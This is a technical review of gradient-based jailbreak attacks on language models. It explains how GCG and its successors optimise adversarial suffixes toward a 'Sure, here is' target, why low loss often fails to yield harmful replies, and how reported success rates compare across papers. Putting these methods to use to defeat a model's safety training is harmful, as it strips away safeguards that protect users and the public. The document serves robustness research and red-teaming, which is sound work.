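# Gradient-based jailbreak attacks on language models: how the loss is minimised and what low loss says about success

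## The attack as a loss to be minimised

A jailbreak is an input that leads a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, usually by presenting the request as part of a role-play or cover story. Gradient-based attacks use an optimisation algorithm instead. The attacker chooses the opening words of a compliant reply, and the algorithm changes part of the prompt step by step until the model assigns those words a high probability. The loss, which the algorithm tries to minimise, measures how improbable the words are. Developers and independent researchers run the same attacks to test how well a model's safety training withstands a determined attacker.

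Prompts with a low loss often fail to produce a harmful reply, and researchers disagree about why. Some blame the search through possible prompts, some blame the step that converts a continuous solution back into text, and others think the loss measures the wrong thing.

### Probabilities, refusals and access

A language model handles text as tokens: words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. To write a reply, the software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token. Under other settings it draws at random, so one prompt can yield many different replies. The probability of a whole string $y_1,\dots,y_H$ after a prompt $x$ is the product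 of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_H \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

A model trained only on internet text will continue abusive text as readily as any other. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the two usual remedies. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on tasks phrased as instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. After such training, when a user asks for help with a crime, the model assigns most of the probability to tokens that begin a refusal. A compliant opening is still possible, because the last function in the model's calculation gives every token a probability above zero. The attacker's task is to find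 a prompt that gives the compliant opening a high probability.

The attacker controls only part of the prompt. Chat software wraps the user's message in special marker tokens, the last of which marks the start of the model's reply, so a few fixed tokens always separate the attacker's text from the output. Carlini and colleagues point out that most earlier text attacks assumed control of the tokens immediately before the output, which is an easier problem.

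Computing a gradient also requires access to the model's internals. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as full access to the weights, the architecture and the training pipeline, though not necessarily to the training data. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the replies. With white-box access, one forward pass gives the loss and one backward pass gives its gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change if each input number changed slightly. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are published. For a closed model only the developer can, although a suffix found on open models sometimes works on closed ones too.

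### The target loss

The best-known attack of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. It leaves the user's request $q$ as it is and places a suffix $s$ after it, a run of tokens that the attack may change freely. The attacker also fixes a target sentence $y$ of $H$ tokens, normally an affirmative opening that repeats the request, on the pattern of "Sure, here is" followed by whatever the user wanted. The target loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of that sentence:

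$$L_{\text{sum}}(s) = -\log p(y \mid q, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid q, s, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}), \qquad L_{\text{avg}}(s) = \frac{L_{\text{sum}}(s)}{H}$$

Papers use both forms, and the two convert to probabilities differently:

$$p(y \mid q, s) = e^{-L_{\text{sum}}} = e^{-H L_{\text{avg}}}$$

A summed loss of 0.08 means that the target sentence has a probability of about 0.92. An average loss of 0.08 per token over a ten-token sentence means a summed loss of 0.8 and a probability of 0.45. Over thirty tokens, the same average means a probability of 0.09.

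Converting a published loss to a probability therefore requires knowing whether the loss is a sum or a mean over tokens. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) use a sum in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*. Their best variant has a mean loss of 0.078 across test prompts on Vicuna, an open chat model, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.92. (This is the geometric mean over the prompts; the ordinary mean can only be equal or higher.) Zou and colleagues list a loss of 0.1 for GCG on strings that average 16 tokens, but do not state beside it whether they summed or averaged. The probability is about 0.90 if they summed and about 0.20 if they averaged.

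The attacker wants a complete harmful answer but optimises only for its opening, partly because this takes less computation. As Carlini and colleagues explain, scoring a full reply would require generating it token by token and backpropagating through every one of those passes, whereas a fixed opening needs a single forward pass. Zou and colleagues add that a complete answer written in advance would prescribe one wording when many others may be more natural for the model. The attacker therefore assumes that a reply which starts by complying will continue to comply. Zou and colleagues also rejected the simpler goal of making only the first word likely, because a suffix that replaced the request with one for a joke would make "Sure" very probable and produce nothing harmful. Repeating the original request in the target sentence guards against this. The same loss remains in standard use, for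 instance in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026).

### Why tokens resist gradient descent

Gradient descent reduces the loss through many small changes to the input, so it works when the input can change by small amounts. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but there is no token a tiny distance from "house" in the direction the gradient indicates. The attacker also cannot try every possible suffix. Falcon 7B Instruct, one of the models in Geisler and colleagues' experiments, has a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, which allows roughly $10^{96}$ different suffixes of twenty tokens.

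Carlini and colleagues tried to make models emit short toxic phrases, first through text and then, for models that accept pictures, through the pixels of an image. The image attack succeeded every time on all four systems they tested. The better of their two text attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna. They then built test problems on GPT-2, an older, unaligned model, using only problems that a brute-force search had already solved. The same text attack solved 11% of them, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Since every problem had a solution, the failures came from the search and were not evidence that a model was robust.

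### One step of GCG

GCG uses the gradient as a guide to which tokens are worth trying. It begins with the one-hot encoding of each suffix token, a vector with one entry per vocabulary item, holding a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else. The model turns this vector into an embedding, the shorter list of numbers it computes with, by taking a weighted sum of the embeddings of all tokens. The arithmetic would work equally well with weights between 0 and 1, so the loss has a slope with respect to every entry, including the entries of tokens that are absent. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, derive it with the chain rule. If $e_i$ is the embedding at position $i$ and $e_v$ the embedding of token $v$, the slope is

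$$g_{v,i} = \nabla_{e_i} L \cdot e_v$$

and the estimated change in loss from replacing the current token $u$ by $v$ is $g_{v,i} - g_{u,i}$. One backward pass gives this estimate for every token at every position.

An invented vocabulary has four words, *mip*, *tal*, *rov* and *sen*, with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (2, 2). The current suffix is "mip tal", and its summed loss is 2.00, which gives the target sentence a probability of 0.14. The backward pass returns a gradient of (0.5, −0.3) at the first position and (−0.2, 0.4) at the second. At the first position, the dot product of the gradient with each word's embedding gives a slope of 0.5 for *mip* and −0.5 for *rov*, so replacing *mip* with *rov* should lower the loss by 1.0. The other swaps are estimated the same way.

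| New suffix | Slope of new word | Slope of old word | Estimated loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rov tal | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| tal tal | −0.3 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| sen tal | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.90 | not measured |
| mip mip | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| mip rov | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| mip sen | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.00 | not measured |

The attack now shortlists the words with the lowest slopes at each position, here two per position, which leaves out *sen* both times. It runs the model on the shortlisted swaps and records the true loss of each. The swap with the lowest estimated loss, "rov tal", actually raises the loss. The attack keeps "mip mip", which has a measured loss of 1.10 and raises the probability of the target sentence to 0.33. The next step starts from "mip mip" with a new gradient.

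With four words, the shortlist saves two measurements. With 65,000 tokens and twenty positions, there are 1.3 million possible swaps at every step, and GCG measures only a random sample from the shortlists. Even so, according to Geisler and colleagues, such discrete attacks typically take more than 100,000 model calls. In Zou and colleagues' algorithm, the best candidate in the sample replaces the current suffix even when the candidate has a higher loss, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

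The estimates in the table are inaccurate because a slope holds only for very small moves, and a swap jumps from one embedding to another. GCG can work with inaccurate estimates because it uses them only to shortlist swaps, then picks the final one by measured loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the backward pass with a predicted gradient, which need not be exact as long as the shortlist contains some good swaps.

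GCG builds on two earlier methods. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used one-hot gradients to choose which character to change in order to fool a text classifier. In one example, changing a single letter made the classifier move a news story from "World" to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added the step of shortlisting replacements and then measuring each one exactly. It was designed to find prompts that reveal what a model has learned, such as how to tell a positive film review from a negative one, rather than to attack the model. AutoPrompt picks one position and tries replacements there, while GCG draws its candidates from all positions at once. With the same number of forward passes, this change raised Zou and colleagues' success rate at making Vicuna output an exact string from 25% to 88%.

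### Three links between low loss and success

Researchers summarise an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the model's reply is judged a success. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a person or another language model, and the choice affects what counts as success. Rates for the same attack vary widely between models. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran ordinary GCG on five open models, with GPT-4 as the judge, and found rates from 11% on a DeepSeek model to 94% on a Mistral one. Comparing rates across papers is even riskier. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published conclusions about which attack or model is better rest on rates that measure different things.

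Between a low loss and a harmful reply lie up to three links, and each can break separately.

**The solution must still work after rounding.** Some attacks relax the discrete choice of tokens. They let each position hold a weighted blend, such as 60% *mip* and 40% *rov*, and run ordinary gradient descent on the weights. The possible blends form a simplex, the set of non-negative weights that sum to one, with the real tokens at its corners. An attacker cannot type a blend into a chat window, so they must finish by rounding each blend to a real token, for instance the one with the largest weight. Suppose that the 60/40 blend, in the second position after *mip*, has a relaxed loss of 0.10. Rounding gives "mip mip", whose discrete loss is 1.10. This increase of 1.00 is the rounding gap, and the probability of the target sentence falls from 0.90 to 0.33. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*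 (2026) uses the name "projection gap" for the same problem in attacks that optimise free-floating embeddings and then move each to its nearest real token. GCG has no rounding gap, because every loss it compares comes from real tokens.

**The model must produce the target sentence.** A summed loss below $\log 2$, about 0.69, guarantees this under greedy decoding. The whole sentence then has a probability above one half, so each of its tokens does too, and each is the most probable choice at its position. A low average loss does not guarantee it. Suppose the first token of a ten-token target has a probability of 0.05 and the other nine have 0.99 each. The average loss is only 0.31, but a refusal word can easily have most of the remaining 95% at the first position. The loss scores the later tokens given the correct first token, which greedy decoding would then never produce. *Don't Say No*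 (2024) attributes many GCG failures to this pattern, in which the first tokens carry a disproportionate share of the loss. In its experiment tracking suffixes over a GCG run, the suffix with the lowest loss did not have the highest success rate.

For an attack to succeed, the reply must go on to give harmful content after the target sentence. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) collected 800 GCG attacks on four models from the Llama and Gemma families and labelled the replies by hand. They counted a reply as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. On each model, about 90% of the attacks failed. As the loss fell, outright refusals became rarer, but more replies stopped short or strayed from the request, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. When the researchers wrote the target sentence into the start of the reply themselves, which amounts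 to a loss of zero, refusals disappeared but success did not rise significantly. Xu and colleagues describe a related failure in which the reply opens with the target sentence and then turns to an apology.

A short calculation shows how much of the result the target loss can control. Write $T$ for the event that the reply opens with the target sentence:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(T)\,P(\text{harm} \mid T) + \bigl(1 - P(T)\bigr)\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{not } T)$$

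Minimising the loss raises $P(T)$ but does not directly affect the other two quantities. If $P(T) = 0.92$ and 15% of continuations are harmful, the first term is about 0.14. Zhu and colleagues contrast this loss with the ideal objective, which is the total probability of all harmful replies, whatever their opening. No attacker can compute that total because there are far too many such replies.

The second term accounts for attacks that succeed without the target sentence, when the model complies in its own words. Even so, *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) reports that suffixes with a high target loss on a Vicuna model generally failed. Among low-loss suffixes, the losses of successes and failures overlapped too much to tell the two apart.

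### Where researchers place the break

Those who call for better token search argue that most attacks never reach a low loss on real tokens, so the later links rarely matter. They can point to Carlini and colleagues' unsolved test problems and to evidence that the gradient is a crude guide. *ADAPT* (2026) compares GCG's ranking with true changes in loss, though on a different task, finding text that activates a chosen feature inside a model. Among the shortlisted swaps that lowered the loss, good and middling ranks were about equally common. Across the whole vocabulary, better-ranked tokens lowered the loss more often, so the gradient carries some information, but too little to order a shortlist.

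Advocates of relaxation agree that the search is hard and want to search among blends of tokens, where gradient descent works as designed. Their approach succeeds only if the prompt still works after the blends are rounded to single tokens. Geisler and colleagues remark that effective relaxed prompts seem much easier to find than effective discrete ones, and they keep the blends close to the corners of the simplex so that little is lost in rounding.

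Critics of the objective argue that the failure occurs after rounding to discrete tokens. Even if the optimiser works perfectly, they argue, the model's first token can be wrong, or its reply can open as intended but contain nothing useful. Zhu and colleagues provide strong evidence for this on the models they tested by forcing the reply to begin with the target opening. This is equivalent to a loss of zero, which no improvement in search could lower.

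Results that seem to favour one account often come from a task that omits a step between low loss and a successful jailbreak. Zou and colleagues, for example, tested whether attacks could make Llama-2 output exact strings. The two older methods that ran gradient descent on continuous stand-ins for tokens ended with losses of 4.5 and 5.0 and reproduced none of the strings. AutoPrompt reached a loss of 0.9 and reproduced 3%, while GCG reached 0.3 and reproduced 57%. Lower loss went with more success, but success only required the model to output the target, so the test could not detect a useless continuation. Other experiments change two things at once. Xu and colleagues raised the success rate on Llama-2 from GCG's 54% to 100% with a method that alters both the loss and the ranking of candidate tokens, so we cannot tell from that figure alone which of the two had been limiting GCG.

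## The view that failed attacks need better token search

The case for better token search assumes that the target loss is a good enough guide. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) provides the best argument for it by comparing GCG with MAGIC, a variant that minimises the same loss but picks its token swaps differently. On 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model with extensive safety training, GCG succeeded on 27 and MAGIC on 37, so MAGIC found a working suffix for at least ten requests on which GCG had found none. Because a working suffix existed for those requests and minimising the same loss led to it, neither the model's robustness nor the loss can explain GCG's failures on them.

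A greedy search can run out of steps. Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, found that GCG took about 2,000 steps to converge on one request to Llama-2, while attackers in these experiments usually stop at 1,000. A search can also settle in a local minimum, which here is a suffix that no single token swap improves, even though changing two tokens together would. The suffix a run ends with then depends on the one it started from. Jia and colleagues tracked the loss on one request from five starting suffixes, four of which repeated a single punctuation mark. The loss fell at different speeds, fastest from the fifth suffix, which came from an attack on another request. The model, request and loss function stayed the same, so the difference came from the search.

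### Why the estimate errs over long distances

To see where GCG's estimate of a swap goes wrong, hold everything fixed except the embedding at one suffix position. Replacing token $u$ with token $v$ moves that embedding by $\Delta = e_v - e_u$. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss at $e_u$, Taylor's theorem gives

$$L(e_v) = L(e_u) + G \cdot \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at some point on the straight line between the two embeddings. The term $G \cdot \Delta$ is GCG's estimate of the change. GCG ignores the last term, which records how much the slope itself changes along the way. If the curvature on that line never exceeds $M$ in size, the error obeys

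$$\bigl|\,L(e_v) - L(e_u) - G \cdot \Delta\,\bigr| \;\le\; \tfrac{M}{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

Doubling the distance in a fixed direction doubles the predicted change but quadruples the possible error. A token search cannot reduce this error by taking shorter steps, the way ordinary gradient descent can.

The invented vocabulary from the previous section shows the effect. Swapping *mip*, at (1, 0), for *rov*, at (−1, 0), covers a squared distance of 4. The estimate was a fall of 1.00, but the loss rose by 0.30, an error of 1.30. The other three measured swaps each covered a squared distance of 2 and had errors of at most 0.30.

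One remedy is to penalise distant tokens. *Faster-GCG* (2024) adds a term proportional to $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ to each token's slope before ranking. With a penalty of 0.5 per unit of distance, *rov* scores −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.50 and *tal* scores −0.3 + 0.71 = 0.41. Lower scores are better, so *tal* now ranks first, which matches its lower measured loss. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that a model handles abnormally, considers only tokens close to the current one. Both methods can miss distant tokens that would lower the loss.

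GCG compensates for the gradient's inaccuracy by measuring many candidates. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) notes that if the gradient accurately reflected the effect of each swap, a shortlist of one token would be enough.

### How good the ranking is

*ADAPT* shows how far the real ranking is from that ideal, although its measurements come from activating features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, rather than from jailbreaks. For 50 features, the researchers returned to the prompts GCG had passed through and tried new swaps on them. They drew half the swaps from GCG's shortlist and half from the model's own predictions of likely tokens, without using the gradient.

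Among the shortlisted swaps that helped, highly ranked swaps were hardly more common than middle-ranked ones, but the best-ranked swaps accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. This matters because GCG keeps only the best candidate at each step. A ranking that poorly separates helpful from unhelpful swaps can still be useful if it sometimes puts an excellent one near the top.

Many of the helpful swaps drawn from the model's predictions were near the very bottom of GCG's gradient ranking, and most of these were punctuation and formatting tokens. GCG would never have tried them, however many candidates it sampled, because it samples only from a shortlist of the top-ranked tokens.

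The same experiments support the worry about local minima. The researchers ran GCG repeatedly from identical starting prompts on 50 features, chosen to include many hard ones. The median gap between the best and worst results from the same start was 20% of the strongest activation found in a large text collection. Starting from text the model had written gave better results than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. Penalising unnatural text, which might have smoothed out the local minima, made the results worse.

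ADAPT first grows several short prompts token by token, keeping the best, and then mixes gradient-guided token swaps with swaps drawn from the model's predictions. It beat GCG on 70.4% of 486 features. GCG measured only 32 candidates per prompt at each step, far fewer than in most jailbreak experiments, so it had less chance to correct a poor ranking. In this task, though, the goal is a high activation, so failing to reach one is a failure of search and not of the objective.

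### Direction and step size

Xu and colleagues trace part of the error to the dot product. The predicted fall in loss is

$$S = -G \cdot \Delta = \lVert G \rVert \,\lVert \Delta \rVert \, C$$

where $C$ is the cosine of the angle between the move and the direction of steepest descent. A token can score well because it lies in the right direction or merely because it is far away. In the invented example, *rov* has a predicted fall of 1.0 and *tal* one of 0.8, so GCG prefers *rov*. But *tal* lies closer to the direction of steepest descent, with a cosine of 0.97 against 0.86. It gets most of the predicted benefit from a much shorter move.

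Combining this formula with the error bound shows why the angle matters. To obtain a predicted fall of $S$, a swap has to travel a distance of $S/(\lVert G \rVert C)$, so the actual fall is at least

$$S - \frac{M\,S^2}{2\,\lVert G \rVert^2\, C^2}$$

For the same predicted fall, halving the cosine quadruples the possible error. Xu and colleagues prove a version of this for the average swap their method makes. Their proof assumes that the loss is a smooth function of the embeddings and that every shortlisted token has a positive cosine. It guarantees progress only if the curvature $M$ is small enough, given the distances between real tokens, so it explains why their ranking might help but doesn't show that it will.

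Their method, TAO-Attack, keeps the tokens with the highest cosines and samples from them, favouring those with larger predicted falls in loss. It still makes the final choice by measured loss. To test the ranking alone, they used it in GCG against Llama-2-7B-Chat without changing the loss. Success rose from 55% to 65%, and the mean number of steps fell from 702 to 620. Adding random sampling to GCG's old ranking left success at 55%, so sampling was not the reason for the gain. On requests where both rankings succeeded, the loss fell faster with the new one and varied less between requests. The same change raised the success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack from 65% to 75%. All these rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests a test set of about 20 requests, so each gain may amount to two more successful requests.

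The ablation also helps to explain TAO-Attack's 100% success rate on Llama-2. Xu and colleagues kept the new ranking and replaced the loss with one that also penalises refusals after the target sentence. This raised success from 65% to 100%, a gain of 35 points compared with 10 from the ranking, and cut the mean number of steps to 261. They did not test the new loss with GCG's old ranking, so some of the 35-point gain may depend on combining the two changes.

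### Why a rough gradient can be enough

GCG can work even when the gradient ranks swaps unreliably, because it chooses the final swap by measured loss. Suppose 2% of the shortlisted swaps would lower the loss, and GCG measures the loss for 200 swaps picked at random from the shortlist. The chance that at least one helps is $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98%. If a worse gradient halved the share of helpful swaps to 1%, the chance would still be about 87%.

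The margin disappears once helpful swaps become rare. If only 0.1% of the shortlist would lower the loss, the chance of finding one is 18%, and halving that share cuts the chance to about 10%. A better ranking should therefore matter most late in a run, when few helpful swaps remain.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* puts the first half of this reasoning to the test. The researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts the gradient from a hidden state, the list of numbers a model computes partway through a forward pass. They used the predicted gradient to build GCG's shortlist and left the rest of the attack alone. On 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the success rates were close to those with the exact gradient:

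| Model | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The confidence intervals overlap in every row, and the version with predicted gradients processed between 1.5 and 3 times as many requests per second.

In a separate experiment in the same paper, the researchers changed the embeddings directly over ten gradient steps, without the final check that compares candidates by their measured loss. Replacing the exact gradient with the predicted one lowered the success rate from 72.1% to 18.7% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.3% to 15.4% on Llama-2-7B. The researchers suspect that errors build up from one step to the next. In GCG, a bad candidate only wastes a measurement, because the final check screens it out.

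The GCG runs lasted only 25 steps, so they don't show whether a rough gradient would still suffice late in a long run. The experiment's random baseline was a suffix of random tokens with no search, which succeeded on 8.1% of the HarmBench requests to Llama-2. A control that made random swaps and chose among them by measured loss would have shown how much the gradient contributes. Such swaps can work well when they are scored with a better objective.

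### Changing the search but keeping the loss

Several groups have changed how GCG searches for tokens without changing the loss it minimises. The simplest change is to add momentum. GCG computes a new gradient at every step, and a single swap can change that gradient considerably, so the shortlist of candidate tokens may also change a lot between steps. *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (Zhang and Wei, 2024) combines the current gradient with those of earlier steps, so that tokens that have looked promising for several steps stay on the shortlist. This is meant to make the loss fall more steadily. In Li and colleagues' comparison on Llama-2, momentum raised the success rate from 54% to 56%, a difference of one request out of 50.

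MAGIC changes which positions the attack edits, whereas ordinary GCG picks them at random. Over 1,000 steps of GCG, Li and colleagues noticed that the swaps with the lowest loss usually replaced a token whose slope was positive. MAGIC therefore edits only positions whose current token has a positive slope, and if $j$ positions qualify, it changes about $\sqrt{j}$ of them at once. Fewer measurements go to unpromising positions, so the loss should fall in fewer steps. The mean number of steps dropped from 510 to 334, and the time per request fell by about a third.

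The sign of the slope only roughly indicates where a swap will help. A position with a negative slope may still have a replacement token whose slope is far more negative, but MAGIC skips that position.

I-GCG, the attack by Jia and colleagues, begins each step as GCG does, by measuring the loss for single swaps. It then combines the best few, adding one swap at a time and measuring the loss after each addition. In the invented example, the two best swaps turn "mip tal" into "mip mip", with a loss of 1.10, and "tal tal", with a loss of 1.40. Combining them gives "tal mip". The loss would be 0.50 if their effects added up, but the effect of one token depends on the others, so the attack has to measure the combination. The best single swap remains an option, so combining can never make a step worse than GCG's.

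This allows the loss to drop further at each step. On the request where GCG took about 2,000 steps to converge, the combined updates took about 400. Across the test set, success on Llama-2 rose from 54% to 72%. In the version published in 2025, Jia and colleagues add that the extra measurements lengthened each step by less than 2% and total running time fell from 38.3 to 31.9 hours.

Jia and colleagues also changed where the search begins. They first attacked a request that was easy to jailbreak, then started the attacks on other requests from the resulting suffix. On average, the loss fell faster than with combined updates, and success rose to 68%. However, finding the first suffix takes additional computation.

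The table collects the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each row compares GCG before and after a change to the search, with the loss unchanged.

| Change to the search | Reported by | Success | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Li and colleagues | 54% → 56% | 510 → 503 |
| Positions chosen by slope, several swaps at once | Li and colleagues | 54% → 74% | 510 → 334 |
| Best single swaps combined | Jia and colleagues | 54% → 72% | 510 → 418 |
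| Start from an easier request's suffix | Jia and colleagues | 54% → 68% | 510 → 64 |
| Direction ranked before step size | Xu and colleagues | 55% → 65% | 702 → 620 |

With only 50 requests, these gains are uncertain. Treating the two sets of runs as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 38 points for MAGIC's 20-point gain. The mean step counts are even harder to interpret. With the borrowed starting suffix, 32% of requests failed. If those runs had continued to a limit of 1,000 steps, they would have added 320 steps to the mean. The reported mean of 64 must therefore leave out the failures or come from runs with a much lower limit.

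### Looking one step ahead

All of these methods still keep the candidate with the lowest loss. Xiao (2026), in *TACS*, argues that this choice is short-sighted, because the best swap now may lead to a suffix that few further swaps can improve. TACS scores each candidate $a$ by

$$E(a) = L_{\text{now}}(a) + \beta\,L_{\text{first}}(a) - \gamma\,\Delta_1(a)$$

and prefers low scores. $L_{\text{now}}$ is the usual target loss, $L_{\text{first}}$ is the loss on the first target tokens alone, and $\Delta_1$ is a forecast, made from gradient information, of how much the next step could improve the candidate. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much the extra terms count. A further correction penalises candidates that the forecast favours much more strongly than a simpler rule without it would.

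Xiao optimised one suffix on 20 HarmBench requests and tested it on 200. Xiao allowed every method 500 steps, including GJO, an earlier attack that loosens GCG's objective.

| Model | GCG | GJO | TACS without look-ahead | Full TACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.5% | 61.5% | 80.5% | 96.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30.8% | 64.0% | 67.5% | 77.8% |

Looking ahead accounts for 15.5 points on Llama-3 and about 10 on Llama-2. Most of the advantage over GCG remains without looking ahead. Part of this remaining advantage may come from the term for the first target tokens, which changes the objective as well as the search.

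The loss curves are evidence against treating the loss as a reliable guide to success. On Llama-3, the losses of GCG and GJO kept falling after about step 350, but their success rates barely changed. TACS did not always have the lowest loss, yet its success rate rose earlier and continued to rise. Xiao's result supports better search in the sense that choosing candidates differently produced more jailbreaks, but the method sometimes rejects the candidate with the lowest loss.

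### Whether the baselines get a fair chance

One objection to all these results is that researchers take more care over their own method than over the ones they compare it with, most clearly in the choice of starting suffix. I-GCG's 100% success rate on Llama-2 was achieved by starting from a suffix found for an easier request. When Xu and colleagues gave I-GCG a fixed starting suffix, its rate fell to 68%, while TAO-Attack reached 92% from the same suffix. Much of I-GCG's lead over ordinary GCG therefore comes from its starting suffix, which GCG could also have used.

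The baseline figures may also be less independent than they look. In three settings, Li and colleagues report exactly the same success rates and mean step counts for GCG as Jia and colleagues. Separate runs of a randomised search would be unlikely to match exactly, so the later paper probably reused the earlier results. Xu and colleagues report the same 54% success rate for GCG in their main table.

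Results can differ widely even when researchers seem to have run GCG themselves. Jia and colleagues tried GCG with a longer target sentence, in which the model also describes its output as harmful, and recorded 82% success on Llama-2. Xu and colleagues recorded 55% for GCG with the same kind of target on the same model. This 27-point gap is larger than any gain in the table of search changes. Across papers, GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B ranges from 17% after 25 steps to the 88% that *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* attributes to the original GCG paper. These experiments differ in their requests, judges and number of steps, and in whether a single suffix had to work for many requests.

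Careful tuning does not fully explain these attacks' success. Xu and colleagues varied four of TAO-Attack's settings on Llama-2, and its success rate stayed between 95% and 100%, so the result does not depend on one lucky choice of settings. The most convincing evidence that better search helps comes from adding a single change to several existing attacks. Li and colleagues added MAGIC's update to the momentum attack and raised its success rate from 56% to 70%. Adding it to probe sampling, which uses a small model to screen candidates, left success at 60% but saved some steps. I-GCG was already at 100%, and the update cut its mean number of steps from 55 to 23. These results do not show which optimiser is best for the same amount of compute, since the compute per step varies between methods.

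In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, plain GCG has the highest success rate. With the longer target sentence and no special starting suffix, they list 82% for GCG, 64% for MAGIC and 62% for I-GCG's combined updates. The 82% matches the figure that Jia and colleagues reported, but Xu and colleagues reported 55%, which would put plain GCG last. If the 82% is right, faster updates can reduce success when the target is harder to reach.

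## The view that blended tokens make the search easier

Advocates of relaxation want to avoid the long jumps that make GCG's estimates unreliable. If a position can hold a blend of tokens, the attacker can move the suffix a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, compute a new gradient and move again. With the same bound $M$ on the curvature as before, a step of size $\eta$ against the gradient $G$ gives

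$$L(e - \eta G) \;\le\; L(e) - \eta\,\lVert G \rVert^2 + \tfrac{M}{2}\,\eta^2\,\lVert G \rVert^2$$

Halving the step halves the predicted decrease in loss but quarters the largest possible error. The loss must therefore fall whenever $\eta$ is below $2/M$, unless the gradient is zero.

Short steps also make it safe to change every position at once. The interactions between tokens that force I-GCG to measure each combination of swaps belong to the error term, so for small moves they too shrink with the square of the step. A relaxed step also takes little compute. It needs one forward and one backward pass, plus another forward pass if the attacker wants to check the rounded suffix, whereas GCG runs the model on hundreds of candidates. The attacker can also use standard optimisers for training neural networks, such as momentum or Adam, which adjusts the step for each number according to the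 recent size of its gradient.

The real tokens are corners of the simplex, so every real suffix is also a candidate in the relaxed search. The lowest relaxed loss therefore cannot be higher than the lowest discrete loss, but it can be much lower. In the invented example, a blend of *mip* and *rov* reached a loss of 0.10, while the best real suffix GCG measured had a loss of 1.10.

### Three relaxed spaces

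The loosest relaxation ignores the vocabulary and optimises the embedding vectors themselves. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, place a few free vectors after the request and update all of them at every step:

$$e \leftarrow e - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_e L)$$

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every number moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The researchers also tried plain gradient descent, normalised gradient descent, momentum and Adam, and found the signed update the most stable. They did not limit the vectors' values. In the invented vocabulary, a free vector could reach (5, −4), which no blend of the four words can produce because none has a negative second coordinate.

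With this much freedom, the attack almost always works. Schwinn and colleagues attacked requests one at a time on four open models and counted a request as solved if any reply during the optimisation passed a check for refusal phrases. By that measure they solved every request, except on Vicuna with a single free vector, where they solved 99.4%. A stricter measure counts only the reply from the first step at which the model produces the target sentence. In one case the success rate was 68.5% by this measure and 100% by the looser one, so producing the target sentence did not guarantee a successful reply. When the researchers optimised one set of vectors for many requests, the vectors from the last step worked less well than earlier ones.

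Free embeddings are useful only to an attacker who runs the model on their own hardware, but that attacker never has to convert them to real tokens. Researchers still develop such attacks. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes one that runs in several rounds and concentrates on requests that failed in earlier rounds.

An attacker who needs real text can instead search the simplex, where each position holds a list of weights $x$ and the model receives the blend $\sum_j x_j e_j$. Projected gradient descent, exponentiated gradient descent and an attack called ADC all do this, but they use different rules to update the weights.

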